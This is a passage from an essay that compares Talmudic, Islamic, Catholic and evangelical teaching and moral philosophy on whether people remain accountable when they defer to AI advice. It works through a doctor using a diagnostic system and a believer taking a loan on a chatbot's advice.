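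The rule is strict with a believer who follows a chatbot's advice. If he takes a forbidden loan because the chatbot told him to, he is in the same position as the agent, a competent adult who could have refused and should have put God's words first.

When a person delegates to an AI agent, he becomes the sender. If the agent takes out a loan and he never sees the terms, could he argue that the sin is the machine's because there is no agent for a transgression?

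Hadran's *Bava Metzia 10* covers a similar rabbinic debate. A person can acquire an object when it lands in his courtyard, and a thief must pay the penalty for theft if a stolen animal turns up in his courtyard. But if a courtyard acquires things as its owner's agent, the thief's courtyard seems to be an agent for a transgression, which the law generally doesn't recognize. To explain why the owner would still be liable, Ravina proposed that the rule against such agents applies only when the agent is subject to obligations. Rav Samma proposed that it applies only when the agent can choose whether to act. A courtyard has no obligations and no choice, so the owner is liable under either explanation.

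Nevins concludes that a person who appoints a machine likewise remains liable, because the machine is not bound by the commandments and has no free will. Whipping an autonomous vehicle for killing a pedestrian would be as absurd as punishing a courtyard for stealing a goat.

The two explanations give different results when an agent is free to refuse but is not bound by the prohibition himself. In the Talmud's example, a priest sends an ordinary Israelite to betroth a divorced woman for him. The priest may not marry a divorcée, but the Israelite may. Under Ravina's test the priest is liable because the prohibition did not apply to his agent, but under Rav Samma's he is not liable because his agent could have refused.

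This could matter for AI because chatbots now turn down many requests, although Nevins wrote in 2019 that machines could not refuse orders within their operating limits. If such a refusal counted as a choice, Rav Samma's test would release the user, and nobody would be liable, since a machine cannot pay or repent. Ravina's test would still hold the user liable, because a chatbot that can refuse is still under no commandment. Nevins quotes a gloss on the *Shulchan Arukh*, the standard code of Jewish law, that supports Ravina's view that someone without the relevant obligation can be an agent even for a transgression. A defender of Rav Samma could also hold the user liable by denying that a programmed refusal is a choice.

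A 2026 essay in Public Discourse reaches a similar conclusion through the example of the golem, an artificial man who obeys commands. In the Talmud, a rabbi sends one to Rabbi Zeira, who speaks to it, gets no reply and returns it to dust. According to the essay, the golem's silence proves that it could not answer for its conduct, and whoever sends out such a thing is morally and legally responsible for what it does.

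In Talmudic law, if a man sends fire with a child and it burns a neighbour's property, he is exempt in a human court but liable under the laws of Heaven. A person who let a machine do harm might likewise escape a lawsuit but still have to answer to God.

The exception for courtyards shows that the machine is not to blame, but it can be hard to tell which person counts as the sender. A passenger in a self-driving car, for instance, may have no idea how it chooses its route. Nevins lists the designer, the manufacturer, the vendor and the user as candidates, and would hold liable whoever was most responsible for the particular action.

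None of this forbids people to use machines. Nevins cites a rule that lets a man extend the distance he can walk on the Sabbath by sending food with an elephant or a monkey, provided that he watches the animal and a qualified person receives the food. From this and similar cases, Nevins infers that a non-human agent might carry out the middle of a religious task if people who bear the obligation begin and end it. The believer who never sees the loan terms began the task, but no accountable person completes it.

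### A fatwa given in ignorance

In Islamic tradition, when a person receives a legal ruling (fatwa) from someone who lacks the knowledge to give it, "the sin rests on the one who gave it." This rule appears in *Sunan Abi Dawud 3657*, a hadith, or report of what Muhammad said or did. One narrator's version adds that a person who advises his brother while knowing that a different course is right has betrayed him. In a parallel report, *Sunan Ibn Majah 53*, the sin of someone who receives a baseless fatwa falls on whoever issued it. Modern hadith scholars grade both reports *hasan*, or good, one step below the highest grade.

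Under the rule, a mufti sins by answering without the necessary knowledge, not simply by being wrong. The Mufti of Federal Territory's Office in Malaysia cites a commentary that excludes errors arising from different methods of *ijtihad*, a qualified scholar's effort to derive a ruling.

Another hadith in Abu Dawud's collection (336) illustrates the principle. A traveller with a head wound needed to wash before prayer and asked his companions whether he could use clean earth instead of water. They said he could not, so he washed, and died. Muhammad criticised the companions but not the dead man. He said that they had killed him, and asked why they had not inquired when they did not know, since the cure for ignorance is to ask.

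The traveller and the man of God both died after following bad religious advice, but only the man of God is blamed for his own death. He knew the answer and let someone talk him out of it, whereas the traveller did not know and asked people he had reason to trust, so the blame falls on his advisers.

These hadiths need not contradict the Quran's teaching on other people's burdens. If the traveller did nothing wrong by asking and obeying, he had no guilt to pass on, and his companions bear the sin of their own careless answer. He would then differ from the misled people in 16:25, who were already guilty.

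A different hadith places more responsibility on the person who asks. When a companion named Wabisa ibn Ma'bad came to ask about righteousness, Muhammad told him to consult his heart. He said that righteousness is what gives the soul and the heart rest, and sin is what wavers in the breast, "even though people give you a fatwa" in its favour more than once. Al-Nawawi, a thirteenth-century scholar, included the report in his famous collection of forty hadiths and considered its chain of narrators good. Ibn Rajab, who wrote a commentary on the collection a century later, found weaknesses in the chain but accepted the teaching.

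Ibn Rajab limits this to a believer whose heart faith has opened, and to cases where the mufti offers mere conjecture or inclination. Without those limits, it could be read as a license for private judgment. When revelation gives clear evidence, a believer must accept it even if he feels uneasy, as some of Muhammad's companions did about breaking their fast on a journey.

With those limits, the two teachings are compatible. A layman who follows a mufti in good faith is not to blame if the mufti spoke in ignorance. He loses that protection if he suspects the ruling is baseless but uses it as an excuse. In practice, a believer should not act on a permission he doubts in his heart, which resembles Paul's warning against eating while in doubt.

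The veto would not suit every chatbot user. Someone as anxious as the Muslim who wrote to Faraz Rabbani may feel uneasy about lawful things, and needs a trustworthy adviser more than another reason to doubt.

### Aquinas on mistaken conscience

Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century Catholic theologian, argues in the *Summa Theologiae* that it is always wrong to go against one's conscience, even when it is mistaken (I-II, q. 19, a. 5), because the will takes its object as reason presents it. Aquinas thinks that believing in Christ is good and necessary for salvation, but he holds that a person whose reason judged it evil would do wrong by choosing it.

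In the next article, Aquinas says that whether someone is to blame for obeying a mistaken conscience depends on where the mistake came from. If a man believes he ought to sleep with another man's wife, he is to blame for acting on that belief, because he should have known the divine law against it. If he sleeps with another woman because he mistakes her for his wife, his ignorance excuses him unless it came from negligence.

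A person with a negligently mistaken conscience therefore seems to sin whatever he does. Aquinas replies that he is not trapped, because he can correct the mistake, which he must do by finding out what is right.

Question 76 requires everyone to know the articles of faith and the general principles of right conduct, and each person to know the duties of their own station in life. Nobody sins by being ignorant of geometry, or of something that no amount of effort would have taught them. Ignorance is **culpable** when it concerns something a person was both obliged and able to know. It may come from neglect, as when someone is too busy with work to learn what would have kept them from sinning. It is worse when a person chooses to stay ignorant in order to sin more freely.

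The doctor's mistake about a tumour is a mistake of fact, which Aquinas is fairly ready to excuse. But her station in life requires her to know more about medicine than her patients do. If she relies on a diagnostic system, she should know how it performed on similar scans and which cancers it tends to miss, and having forty other scans to read would not excuse her for failing to find out.

The believer's question is about law, where Aquinas is stricter. Still, Aquinas does not blame people for what they could not have learned, and a layman might study a complicated loan contract for weeks without being able to tell whether it is lawful. Aquinas would be much less patient with a man who consulted a chatbot because he expected a more lenient answer than his teacher would give.

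In his third *Quodlibet*, a record of public debates on questions from the audience, Aquinas also asks whether students are excused if they adopt their masters' false opinions. He answers that they may safely follow either side in a disagreement that does not concern faith or morals. On matters of faith or morals, a master's error excuses nobody, because otherwise the followers of Arius, a famous heretic, would have been innocent. Followers also cannot plead that they were simple people, because they should not have been quick to agree on a doubtful matter.

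This is much harsher than the hadith about ignorant fatwas. It is also hard to reconcile with the *Summa*'s allowance for ignorance that nobody could have overcome, unless Aquinas thought the students could always check their master against the common faith of the church. He suggests something like this when he refers them to the rule of faith. A Christian who took a moral question to a chatbot could make the same check on a basic doctrine, but hardly on the detailed terms of a loan.

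### When the adviser is a machine

These jurists and theologians disagree about a good deal, but most of them would see grounds for excusing a person who followed bad advice if he did not know it was wrong and could not reasonably have found out. Some would also ask whether the adviser was fit to give advice.

A person who relies on AI can meet the conditions about knowledge if he makes every check open to him and neither knows nor suspects that the answer is wrong. But he cannot pass the blame to the chatbot. Under the hadith, the sin of an ignorant fatwa "rests on the one who gave it", which presupposes someone who can sin. In Islamic law, only a *mukallaf*, a person of sound mind and full age, is bound by God's commands and answers for keeping them, so a chatbot cannot bear that sin.

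The blame might instead go to the people behind the machine. The Public Discourse essay gives a secular example. Air Canada's chatbot told a customer, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a bereavement discount after flying to his grandmother's funeral. The airline's policy, on another page of its website, required him to apply beforehand. Moffatt took the airline to a tribunal in British Columbia, where it argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected the argument and held the airline liable. Although Moffatt could have found the correct page, the tribunal saw no reason why he should have known to believe it over the chatbot.

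Religious blame is harder to assign. An airline can pay compensation, but God judges persons, so any sin would have to belong to particular people at the company that made the chatbot. An engineer who released it as a source of religious rulings, knowing that it often invented them, might well be guilty of something close to issuing fatwas without knowledge. One who built a general-purpose system and warned users against relying on it for rulings has a much better defence. Unlike a mufti, neither engineer heard the believer's question or answered it.

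So there may be nobody else to take the blame. The believer may still be excused, contrary to what a no-delegation reader might conclude, because an excuse doesn't always require someone else to be at fault. In Rabbi Yehuda's opinion, a lone individual who follows a mistaken court brings no offering, and a communal offering is due only when a majority has acted on the ruling, so when one man acts on it, nobody brings an offering. Aquinas excuses the man who mistakes a stranger for his wife without blaming anyone else. If the believer took proper care, the wrong answer about the loan may simply have been a misfortune.

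But he has lost an important protection. A layman usually cannot tell a sound ruling from a bad one, and under the hadith he doesn't have to. He can say that he asked someone who presented himself as qualified, and that person must answer for the ruling. If he asks a chatbot, he alone must defend the choice of source. Some muftis have made this harder by announcing that nobody may act on an AI's answer as a fatwa, and Questions on Islam's *Is it permissible to ask religious questions to artificial intelligence?* says the same. A believer who has read such a warning can hardly claim he didn't know there was a problem.

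The doctor loses less because she was already responsible for knowing her trade, and she could never have escaped blame just by naming the colleague who told her a scan was clean. She needs grounds for trusting the system, just as she needed them for trusting the colleague.

The believer could regain his protection by asking a scholar who uses AI rather than asking the AI directly. If a mufti uses AI to research a question, checks the result and issues the ruling in his own name, there is again a person who can bear the sin of an ignorant fatwa. If the mufti signs the system's output without checking it, he has ruled without knowledge, and under the hadith's wording he bears the sin.

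## What religious bodies and scholars have said about AI

Churches, Muslim scholars and at least one rabbi have written about AI since 2019, and they agree that a machine cannot answer to God on anyone's behalf. Some reserve only this accountability for people, while others also reserve particular decisions, such as how to treat a patient, how to rule on a religious question or whether to kill an enemy. In a few sentences, the writers seem to reserve all moral judgment for people, and only those sentences would directly support the no-delegation reading.

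### Who wrote the documents

The most authoritative Catholic text on AI is Leo XIV's *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), an encyclical, or formal letter of papal teaching. *Antiqua et Nova*, a note that two Vatican departments issued in January 2025 with Pope Francis's approval, ranks below it. The Vatican's *Statement for the International Congress AI and Medicine* (2025) carries less weight still. The Catholic physician Bernard Ars and Renzo Pegoraro of the Pontifical Academy for Life, the Vatican's bioethics body, signed it for a meeting in Rome.

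Evangelical Protestants have no comparable office, so a statement's weight depends largely on who signs it. The Ethics and Religious Liberty Commission (ERLC), the public-policy arm of the Southern Baptist Convention, released the *Evangelical Statement of Principles* in 2019 with more than 60 signers. According to Christianity Today's *The Gospel of AI* (2019), they included the Convention's president at the time and the magazine's editor in chief. Southern Baptists adopted a resolution on AI in 2023, and the ERLC published *The Work of Our Hands*, a practical guide for churches, in 2025. Lifeway's *Brentwood Statement on Artificial Intelligence and Christian Ministry* (2026) reminds ministers that they are responsible for how they use these tools.

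*Image and Artifact* has no such backing. It names no author, date or signatories. According to the blog Theologia et Vita, the text's structure follows three documents that the International Council on Biblical Inerrancy produced between 1978 and 1986. The borrowed form makes it look more official than it is. Its writers invite anyone who disagrees to test it against scripture, and it is fair to treat it that way, as an argument with no authority beyond its reasons.

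AbuTaleb and colleagues published their paper in June 2026 with the Yaqeen Institute, a Muslim research organisation. They offer general principles and leave definitive rulings to others, so a Muslim could disagree with them without defying a fatwa. National fatwa bodies such as Egypt's Dar al-Ifta have more formal standing but have written more narrowly.

There is less evidence from Jewish sources. In his 2019 legal opinion, Rabbi Nevins noted that some scholars of Jewish law had mentioned AI but had not analysed the field or reached substantial conclusions. His opinion alone cannot show what Jews in general believe about AI.

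### Accountability

In Article 3, the *Evangelical Statement of Principles* approves of AI as an aid to moral decisions because AI "often mimics or exceeds human ability" in processing data and making determinations. But it denies that technology can have moral agency or responsibility. The part of the article that Christianity Today quotes explains that "only humanity will be judged by God", both for what people do and for what their tools do.

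The signers refuse to cede accountability to any AI "that will ever be created", so their reason does not depend on error rates and would still apply to a better AI.

The statement denies that people "can or should" cede their accountability, which is ambiguous. If people cannot cede it, a doctor who adopts a diagnostic system's verdict remains fully accountable, and she can go wrong only by pretending otherwise. If they can but should not, adopting the verdict might be a way of ceding it. Whether deferring to a machine cedes accountability is a practical issue, and David Brenner, a lawyer and founding member of the group AI and Faith, called the statement pioneering but told Christianity Today that it was weaker on the practical issues of cutting-edge technology.

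A sentence in paragraph 46 of the Vatican's note is more favorable to deferring to AI while remaining accountable. It says that people who use AI for a task and "follow its results" are "ultimately responsible for the power they have delegated", which takes for granted that people delegate. In the same paragraph, the Vatican asks that algorithms be trustworthy, secure and transparent, and warns users against becoming overly dependent on them. These conditions for responsible reliance would make little sense if all reliance were wrong.

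Leo XIV likewise wants clear responsibility at every stage, from the designers of a system to the people who "rely on them for concrete decisions" (paragraph 105). He defines accountability as being able to identify who must "account" for a decision, justify it, monitor it and, where necessary, challenge it and repair the harm. In that paragraph, people owe this account to each other. A hospital doctor could be accountable in this sense by explaining why she trusted the system and helping to correct its mistakes.

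Among the Muslim writers, AbuTaleb and colleagues separate accountability before God from **liability**, the duty to compensate someone for a loss. Classical jurists recognised that a person may owe compensation without having sinned, or sin without owing compensation. They held the direct causer of a harm liable even if the act was lawful. Someone who caused it indirectly was liable only if the act was impermissible and its link to the harm was firm. When a harm had both a direct and an indirect causer, the direct causer usually paid.

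An AI system fits neither role, because both require a *mukallaf*. AbuTaleb and colleagues therefore hold the programmer, the company that deployed the system, or the user responsible, depending on how the harm happened. They also reject comparisons with a small child or a trained dog that does damage by accident. Because designers can constrain an AI with guardrails and human approvals, AbuTaleb and colleagues think the harm generally comes from somebody's decision to release an immature system.

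Under these principles, the doctor who enters a wrong diagnosis might owe the patient compensation even if she had good reason to trust the system and committed no sin. Nevins also assigns liability to people, but he reasons from the Talmud's cases about courtyards.

None of this prevents a believer from deferring, since a defender of answerable deference also rejects the excuse that the machine did it.

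### Treatment decisions

The clearest step from accountability to a ban on delegation comes in paragraph 74 of the Vatican's note, which deals with health care. The argument has three parts:

1. Responsibility for patients' well-being, and for decisions that touch their lives, is at the heart of the medical profession.
2. People who carry this responsibility must use "all their skill and intelligence" to reach sound and ethical choices.
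3. "As a result", decisions about treatment must always remain with a human being and "should never be delegated to AI".

The first part would not be enough, because a doctor can take responsibility for a decision she delegated. The second part adds that she owes her patients her own effort. But a skilled doctor knows when a colleague or an instrument is more accurate than she is. If the system makes fewer mistakes on chest scans, overruling it is not obviously the more skilful choice. The Vatican does not discuss this case in the paragraph, although it acknowledges earlier in the note that AI can "augment or even supersede" human work in medical diagnosis.

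The ban also applies only to treatment, not diagnosis. Two paragraphs earlier, the Vatican welcomes AI that assists with diagnosis. The doctor might therefore accept the system's finding that a scan is clear and still decide for herself what to do next. In a busy hospital this distinction could make little practical difference, since patients with clear scans are usually sent home. It would matter if she ordered another test despite the clear scan because she noticed that the patient had been losing weight.

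The Vatican also objects to removing doctors from the process because a patient left to deal with a machine loses a human relationship when illness may already have made him lonely (paragraph 73). That is a good reason not to run a clinic without doctors, but a much weaker reason for a doctor who sits with her patients, listens to them and explains the results to insist on reading every scan herself.

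Pegoraro and Ars quote the ban from paragraph 74 and then ask for closer supervision. They write that a doctor must always question the AI's recommendations "from outside" and must not let impressive results hypnotise her into handing over too much power. They add that she should be able to explain how the system reached its recommendation.

How strict this is depends on what counts as questioning. If the doctor must work through each scan, she can never adopt the system's verdict, but if she may compare its past findings with biopsy results instead, she can then adopt many of its verdicts. The demand for an explanation is harder to meet, because she might know a system is reliable without knowing how it works.

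Pegoraro and Ars want to separate errors that come from a doctor's improper use of an AI system from errors attributable only to the hospital that runs it or the company that made it. The doctor has to answer for how she used the system, but somebody else may be liable for what it got wrong, so the responsibility that must "remain with the human person" need not always remain with her.

### Killing, and decisions that nobody can reverse

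Leo XIV comes closest to discussing AI that outperforms humans in a passage on war. He writes that people sometimes speak of "artificial moral agents", as if machines could distinguish right from wrong more consistently than a human being (paragraph 198). He replies that moral judgment "cannot be reduced to calculation", because it involves conscience, personal responsibility and recognising the other as a person. He plainly doubts that machines are more consistent, but his reply does not rest on their mistakes. He concludes that nobody may leave "lethal or otherwise irreversible decisions" to a machine.

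Conscience and personal responsibility belong in nearly every moral decision, including whether to lend someone money, yet Leo bars only the lethal and irreversible ones here. His reason therefore doesn't fully explain why he draws the line there. One possible explanation is that people can appeal or correct other decisions. Earlier in the encyclical, he objects to systems that exclude people "without the possibility of appeal" (paragraph 104).

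The scope of "otherwise irreversible" is also unclear. The passage is about weapons, and in the next paragraph Leo mentions irreversible decisions "in the context of war". A Catholic who applied the phrase to medicine would have to include the removal of a healthy organ, and might include sending home a patient whose cancer will soon be untreatable. That would put the doctor's case under a much firmer ban than the paragraph on accountability does.

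Leo wants human control over lethal force to be "effective, self-aware and responsible" (paragraph 200). An officer who approved every target on a machine's list without looking would be unlikely to meet that standard. Leo also says people must be able to reconstruct how a system used in war reached its decision, so that blame does not fall on "the machine".

The signers of the evangelical statement had addressed the same subject in Article 10. According to the ERLC's summary, they deny that "human agency or moral culpability in war can be delegated to AI". The denial about culpability repeats Article 3. The denial about agency seems to go further, since a commander who lets a machine choose targets remains culpable but gives up part of the decision.

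The Catholic texts are less absolute about decisions on jobs, credit and public services. Leo XIV worries about automating these decisions because the systems cannot take account of mercy, forgiveness or the hope that people can change. The Vatican's note quotes the same words from Pope Francis, who urged only that people be "cautious about delegating judgments to algorithms" (paragraph 94).

An accurate prediction doesn't settle whether to show mercy. Even if a system correctly predicts that nine in ten applicants with a certain history will fail to repay, a loan officer might have a good reason to give one of them another chance. But a bank could also build second chances into its rules, and a tired loan officer could refuse everybody. So the objection is to a process in which nobody is able to show mercy.

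### Fatwas, sermons and counsel

AbuTaleb and colleagues distinguish between transmitting an established ruling (*naql*) and giving a fatwa. Even a child can transmit a ruling by reading it from a book, and they allow AI to do this for basic, settled matters. Giving a fatwa requires applying general rules to a particular person's circumstances, and they hold that AI must not do this on its own. A chatbot could therefore tell the believer what Muslim scholars agree on about interest, but it should leave the question of his own loan contract to a scholar.

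They reach this ban by a traditional method of weighing benefits against harms. The benefits are considerable because qualified scholars are scarce, particularly where Muslims are a minority, and many people there would realistically have no guidance without AI. The harms are plausible but misapplied rulings, a drift towards the secular assumptions in the training data, and the gradual loss of contact with living scholars. They also rely on a legal maxim that preventing harm takes precedence over securing benefits, and they consider delay in getting a fatwa more an inconvenience than a danger to faith.

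A ban based on weighing benefits against harms could change if the facts changed. A believer who couldn't reach a scholar but had a far more reliable chatbot would have a better case for relying on it than most people have now, though AbuTaleb and colleagues would still worry about what the habit leads to.

AbuTaleb and colleagues also make an argument that depends less on the facts. They argue that *ijtihad* presupposes "accountable authorship", meaning that a scholar forms an intention, can explain the reasoning behind a ruling, and is personally liable for it before God and the community. A model's output has no accountable author in the same way. Some critics object that human scholars are "programmed" too, by their teachers and their culture. AbuTaleb and colleagues reject the materialism behind this objection and add that, because of this difference in authorship, the comparison would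 fail even if the critics were right about training.

AbuTaleb and colleagues do argue from accountability to a limit on delegation, but the accountability is the adviser's. They tell the layman whom to follow and never suggest that he should work out the law of contracts for himself, so their argument does not support the no-delegation reading.

The fatwa bodies of Singapore and Egypt have drawn comparable lines, though the Egyptian worry about inaccuracy should weaken if the tools improve.

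The ERLC's researchers also say people should do certain tasks themselves, mostly for their own sake. They give the example of a pastor who has AI draft his sermons and then edits them lightly. They say it is generally "unwise and unethical" to replace the hard work of preparation this way. They believe God changes a preacher through his study of the Bible, so even a flawless AI-written sermon would leave him unchanged. They add that AI makes mistakes and may favour interpretations that Baptists reject, but a better system could fix both problems.

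Elsewhere in the guide, a church member facing a long wait for a counsellor asks about a therapy chatbot. The researchers strongly discourage using it because they think she needs people from her church beside her. They are relaxed about AI for many administrative jobs and see translation as a great use of it if someone checks the results.

The guide also mentions the account before God in its advice about an intern who has AI summarise the theology books he is supposed to read. It says that he and others in training "will give an account before God" for how they used the gifts that let them study. Here, accountability before God limits the use of AI because of the added duty of stewardship. The intern wastes an opportunity to learn, and he would also be dishonest if he claimed to have read the books. A doctor who finished her training long ago does not waste that training by using a good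 diagnostic system, unless her own skill fades through lack of practice.

*Image and Artifact* reserves preaching, the sacraments and pastoral care for "called and accountable persons" (Article XXI), which resembles the Muslim argument about accountable authorship. It also calls counsel a good "proper to persons" (Article XXII). Taken literally, that would count against asking a chatbot for moral advice, even if the person weighed the answer carefully. But Article XXII is a warning against replacing love and friendship with a machine's company, and applying it to a question about a loan would stretch its meaning.

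### Judgment as a whole

A reader who thinks deferring to AI is forbidden can point to several broader sentences, such as the evangelical signers' declaration that "humans alone bear the responsibility for moral decision making" (quoted in Christianity Today). This could mean that humans must make every moral decision themselves, or that they are responsible for moral decisions however they make them. The second meaning fits better with the rest of Article 3, where the signers praise AI for its skill at "making determinations".

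The Vatican's note says that AI "should assist, not replace, human judgment" (paragraph 70). That sentence comes from a discussion of employment, where the Vatican worries that machines will displace workers or turn them into cogs. It is therefore a poor basis for a rule about what a person owes God when making a decision. The note later quotes the philosopher Nicholas Berdyaev, who called it "unworthy to transfer responsibility from man to a machine" (paragraph 111). Berdyaev was criticising people who blame machines for their problems, so his remark does not apply to someone who defers to AI and accepts the blame.

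AbuTaleb and colleagues want Muslims to treat AI's claims with "disciplined suspicion". They contrast this with "calibrated trust", which starts by assuming that AI is reliable and adjusts when errors appear. In their view, whoever uses an AI's output must verify it.

Their model for this is the early scholars who investigated the people passing on reports about Muhammad. Those scholars went beyond suspicion and examined each transmitter's character and record so that Muslims would know whose reports to accept. Someone who followed their example with AI would refuse to trust a system until it had passed demanding tests, but would then have grounds to trust it on the matters tested, which is a strict form of answerable deference.

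These bodies are unlikely to have banned deference altogether, because a rule that everyone must judge everything alone would undermine their own religious teachers. Popes expect Catholics to take papal teaching seriously, muftis issue rulings for people who cannot derive their own, and Baptist pastors hope their congregations will follow their guidance.

### What would change with a more accurate system

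The documents compare as follows. The last column assumes a system that makes clearly fewer serious errors than the person who would otherwise decide.

| Source | What people may not hand over | Main reasons beyond accountability | Effect of better accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Evangelical Statement of Principles* | Accountability, and human agency in war | Machines are not moral agents | None |
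| ERLC guide | The work of preparing sermons; pastoral counselling | The preacher's growth, human company, AI's mistakes | Removes only the worry about mistakes |
| *Image and Artifact* | Accountability, church offices, and the trust owed to God | A machine is not a person and cannot fear God | None |
| Vatican note | Treatment decisions and the choice to kill | The doctor's duty to use her skill; human moral judgment | Weakens the argument from skill |
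| Pegoraro and Ars | Treatment decisions | Bias, opacity, loss of skill | Reduces some errors; may speed the loss of skill |
| Leo XIV | Lethal and otherwise irreversible decisions | Conscience and recognition of the other person | None |
| AbuTaleb and colleagues | Fatwas and other rulings on personal circumstances | Accountable authorship, misapplied law, loss of contact with scholars | Weakens the worry about misapplied law |
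| Nevins | Liability | A machine is not bound by the commandments | None |

Some objections would become more pressing if AI improved. Pegoraro and Ars suggest that the greatest danger may come from AI's successes in medicine, which could persuade people that medicine is only a technique for curing, not also a way of caring. Leo XIV fears that easy answers weaken personal judgment, and people have more reason to accept an easy answer when it is usually right. He also argues that a more moral AI would not be enough if a few people decided what its morality should be (paragraph 107). A company could build a consistent system around values that most of its users would reject if they knew about them.

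Opacity is a separate problem from error. A system might find tumours extremely well and still give the doctor no reasons she could repeat to a patient. Greater accuracy gives her better reason to rely on it but does not help her explain a particular finding.

Most of the objections to deferring to AI that hold up concern something other than the decision-maker's accountability before God. Patients need company, borrowers may need mercy, and preachers need to study. These are good reasons to keep people involved in particular kinds of work, and a believer would be accountable for ignoring them. But they give a doctor no reason to prefer her own reading of a scan to a better one from an AI, as long as she still looks after the patient.

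By contrast, if the believer with the loan accepts the argument from accountable authorship, he should ask a scholar even when the chatbot is more likely to be right, because nobody will answer for the chatbot's ruling as its author. He would give up some accuracy to have an adviser who shares the responsibility. AbuTaleb and colleagues do not say how much accuracy that is worth.

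## Whether answering for oneself requires judging for oneself

A believer who takes his loan to a scholar because nobody will answer for a chatbot's ruling is still deferring. Most religious bodies have no objection to that. A strict no-delegation reader should have one, because the general argument for that reading applies to human advisers as much as to machines. It has four steps:

1. Each person must give God an account of what they did.
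2. An account states the reasons for what one did.
3. A person who defers cannot state the reasons behind the verdict they adopted.
4. Therefore, a person who defers has no account to give.

The argument is weakest at step 2. Both sides accept step 1, and step 3 is usually true. For example, a doctor who records a diagnostic system's finding that a scan is clear, without working through the scan, cannot point to what makes it clear.

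### Reasons for a verdict and reasons for trusting its source

Suppose a patient asks his doctor why she sent him home. She could give a reason for the verdict, which is that his scan shows no suspicious shadow in either lung. Or she could give a reason for trusting the source of the verdict, which is that the system found the scan clear and has been right on about 950 of every thousand scans like his. Either could be an honest answer.

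If God will accept reasons for trusting a source, the doctor has an account to give and step 4 does not follow. If God will accept only reasons for the verdict itself, step 4 does follow, but step 2 becomes a much stronger claim, which neither Romans 14:12 nor Quran 6:164 makes. The argument persuades only people who don't notice the switch between these two readings. They agree to step 2 because an account obviously contains reasons, and then find they have agreed that it must contain reasons for the verdict itself.

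The strict sense would also forbid far too much, since almost nobody could give an account if no account could rest on somebody else's judgment. The doctor did not run the trials of the drugs she prescribes, and she takes the pathologist's word for what is in a biopsy. Zeiser (2024), in *Owning Decisions*, worries a good deal about AI-supported decisions but grants that people can hardly avoid relying on scientists' findings and other people's testimony. A Christian who reads Romans in English has trusted a translator.

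A no-delegation reader could instead adopt a narrower rule, that people must make the judgments that belong to their own job. Under that rule, the doctor would still be wrong to defer, but the Christian would not. This position is reasonable, but it rests on what doctors owe their patients, and it does not show that accountability before God rules out deference in general.

The doctor might get the missing reasons from the machine, since some diagnostic systems produce a heat map of the parts of an image that most affected the result. Zeiser cites the criticism that such a map shows which parts affected the result, but not whether they should have. If the doctor can check the explanation against the scan, she is judging for herself and no longer deferring. If she can't, and she recites it to the patient anyway, she is offering a reason that isn't her own. *Should Care Robots Answer?* (2026)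 makes sincerity one of the requirements of a proper answer, and her sincere answer is that she trusted the system.

### Answerability and liability

In *Legal and Moral Responsibility* (2009), the legal philosopher Antony Duff describes two stages in holding someone responsible. He imagines someone coming home to find that a driver has hit their parked car. The driver is first *answerable*, because he did it and owes the owner an explanation. He is *liable* to blame only if his explanation is inadequate. Swerving to avoid a small boy would justify what he did, and a steering failure would excuse it if he had looked after the car conscientiously. In both cases he admits that the damage is his to explain. He would deny responsibility altogether if he claimed that somebody else was driving, or that he had been unconscious at the wheel.

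"The machine did it" is the same type of plea as "somebody else was driving", while "I had good grounds for trusting the machine" is like the plea about the steering. A defender of answerable deference can use only the second type, and a doctor who makes that plea admits that she has something to answer for. Duff also thinks moral answerability is strict, meaning that people must explain the harm they cause even by blameless accident. The doctor therefore owes an explanation for a missed tumour whether or not she was at fault.

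Duff's term "warranted" would fit her situation if she trusted a good system that happened to be wrong. Leverick (2009), reviewing his book *Answering for Crime*, recounts his example of a woman who sees a friend with heart trouble lying motionless on the floor and smashes a window to reach him. He turns out to be asleep with his hearing aid off. Duff calls the woman's action warranted, rather than justified or excused, because she acted on a reasonable belief that was false.

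The philosopher David Shoemaker makes a similar distinction in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* (2011), where he argues that responsibility comes in three kinds. A trait or attitude is attributable to a person if it belongs to their character. People are answerable when others can assess the reasons they take to justify their actions, and accountable when others may sanction them for breaking the basic demands of a relationship. His "accountability" is close to Duff's liability and narrower than the account in Romans. According to a review of his later book, *Responsibility from the Margins*, answerability concerns the quality of a person's judgment and accountability concerns their regard for others. A doctor who cares deeply about her patients but trusts a bad system has failed mainly in judgment.

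These distinctions explain why a no-delegation reader may be unimpressed by a promise to take the blame. A hospital director might sign a paper accepting every penalty for a system's mistakes without ever having looked at its record. The courts would have someone to punish, but if a patient's widow asked him why he used the system, he would have nothing to tell her. Zeiser mentions a proposal for "blank check responsibility", which might be enough where people care mainly about having someone to blame. It would not be enough for Paul's readers, who expected to give God an account and not only to suffer the consequences. The no-delegation reader is right that someone who accepts liability but can't give reasons has not given an account.

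Smith (2012), in a reply to Shoemaker also called *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, goes further and argues that answerability is the only kind of moral responsibility. Shoemaker had compared a husband who gives his wife her least favourite flowers every anniversary with a husband who has several affairs. The first wife is only disappointed, while the second reacts by swinging a golf club. Shoemaker took the two cases to involve different kinds of responsibility, but Smith thinks they involve the same kind and that the second husband's failing is far more serious. If she is right, the director's signature is worth even less, because a person with no reasons to defend is not taking moral responsibility at all.

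But Smith's theory also makes it easier for the doctor to answer. For Smith, people answer for whatever reflects their own evaluation of reasons, including most of their beliefs as well as their actions. This holds even if they never consciously thought the reasons through or can't remember them. The doctor's trust in the system reflects her view of what counts as good evidence about a scan, so she is fully answerable for it.

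Smith also writes that if being responsible meant being a fair target for eternal damnation or reward, the conditions for it would have to be much more stringent. She calls this "responsibility as eternal comeuppance", and many believers mean something close to it. The stricter standard probably would not favour the no-delegation reading, though believers might expect it to, because stricter conditions for being responsible make it harder to condemn someone. They would tend to protect a doctor who took care over whom to trust and was unlucky.

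### Opaque systems and the people they affect

The best philosophical support for the strict sense of step 2 comes from work on AI systems that nobody can fully explain. In *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022) argue that a person who makes a decision based on an AI's recommendation is responsible for it only if she has an explanation of the recommendation available. They appeal to the old principle that people are responsible only for what they knowingly do.

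Coeckelbergh (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability*, traces the same principle to Aristotle, who listed the ways a person can fail to know what he is doing, including not knowing the instrument he is using. Coeckelbergh gives the example of a judge who bases a decision on a system's estimate that a defendant will reoffend, without knowing how the system arrived at it. He thinks that, in a sense, the judge does not know what she is doing.

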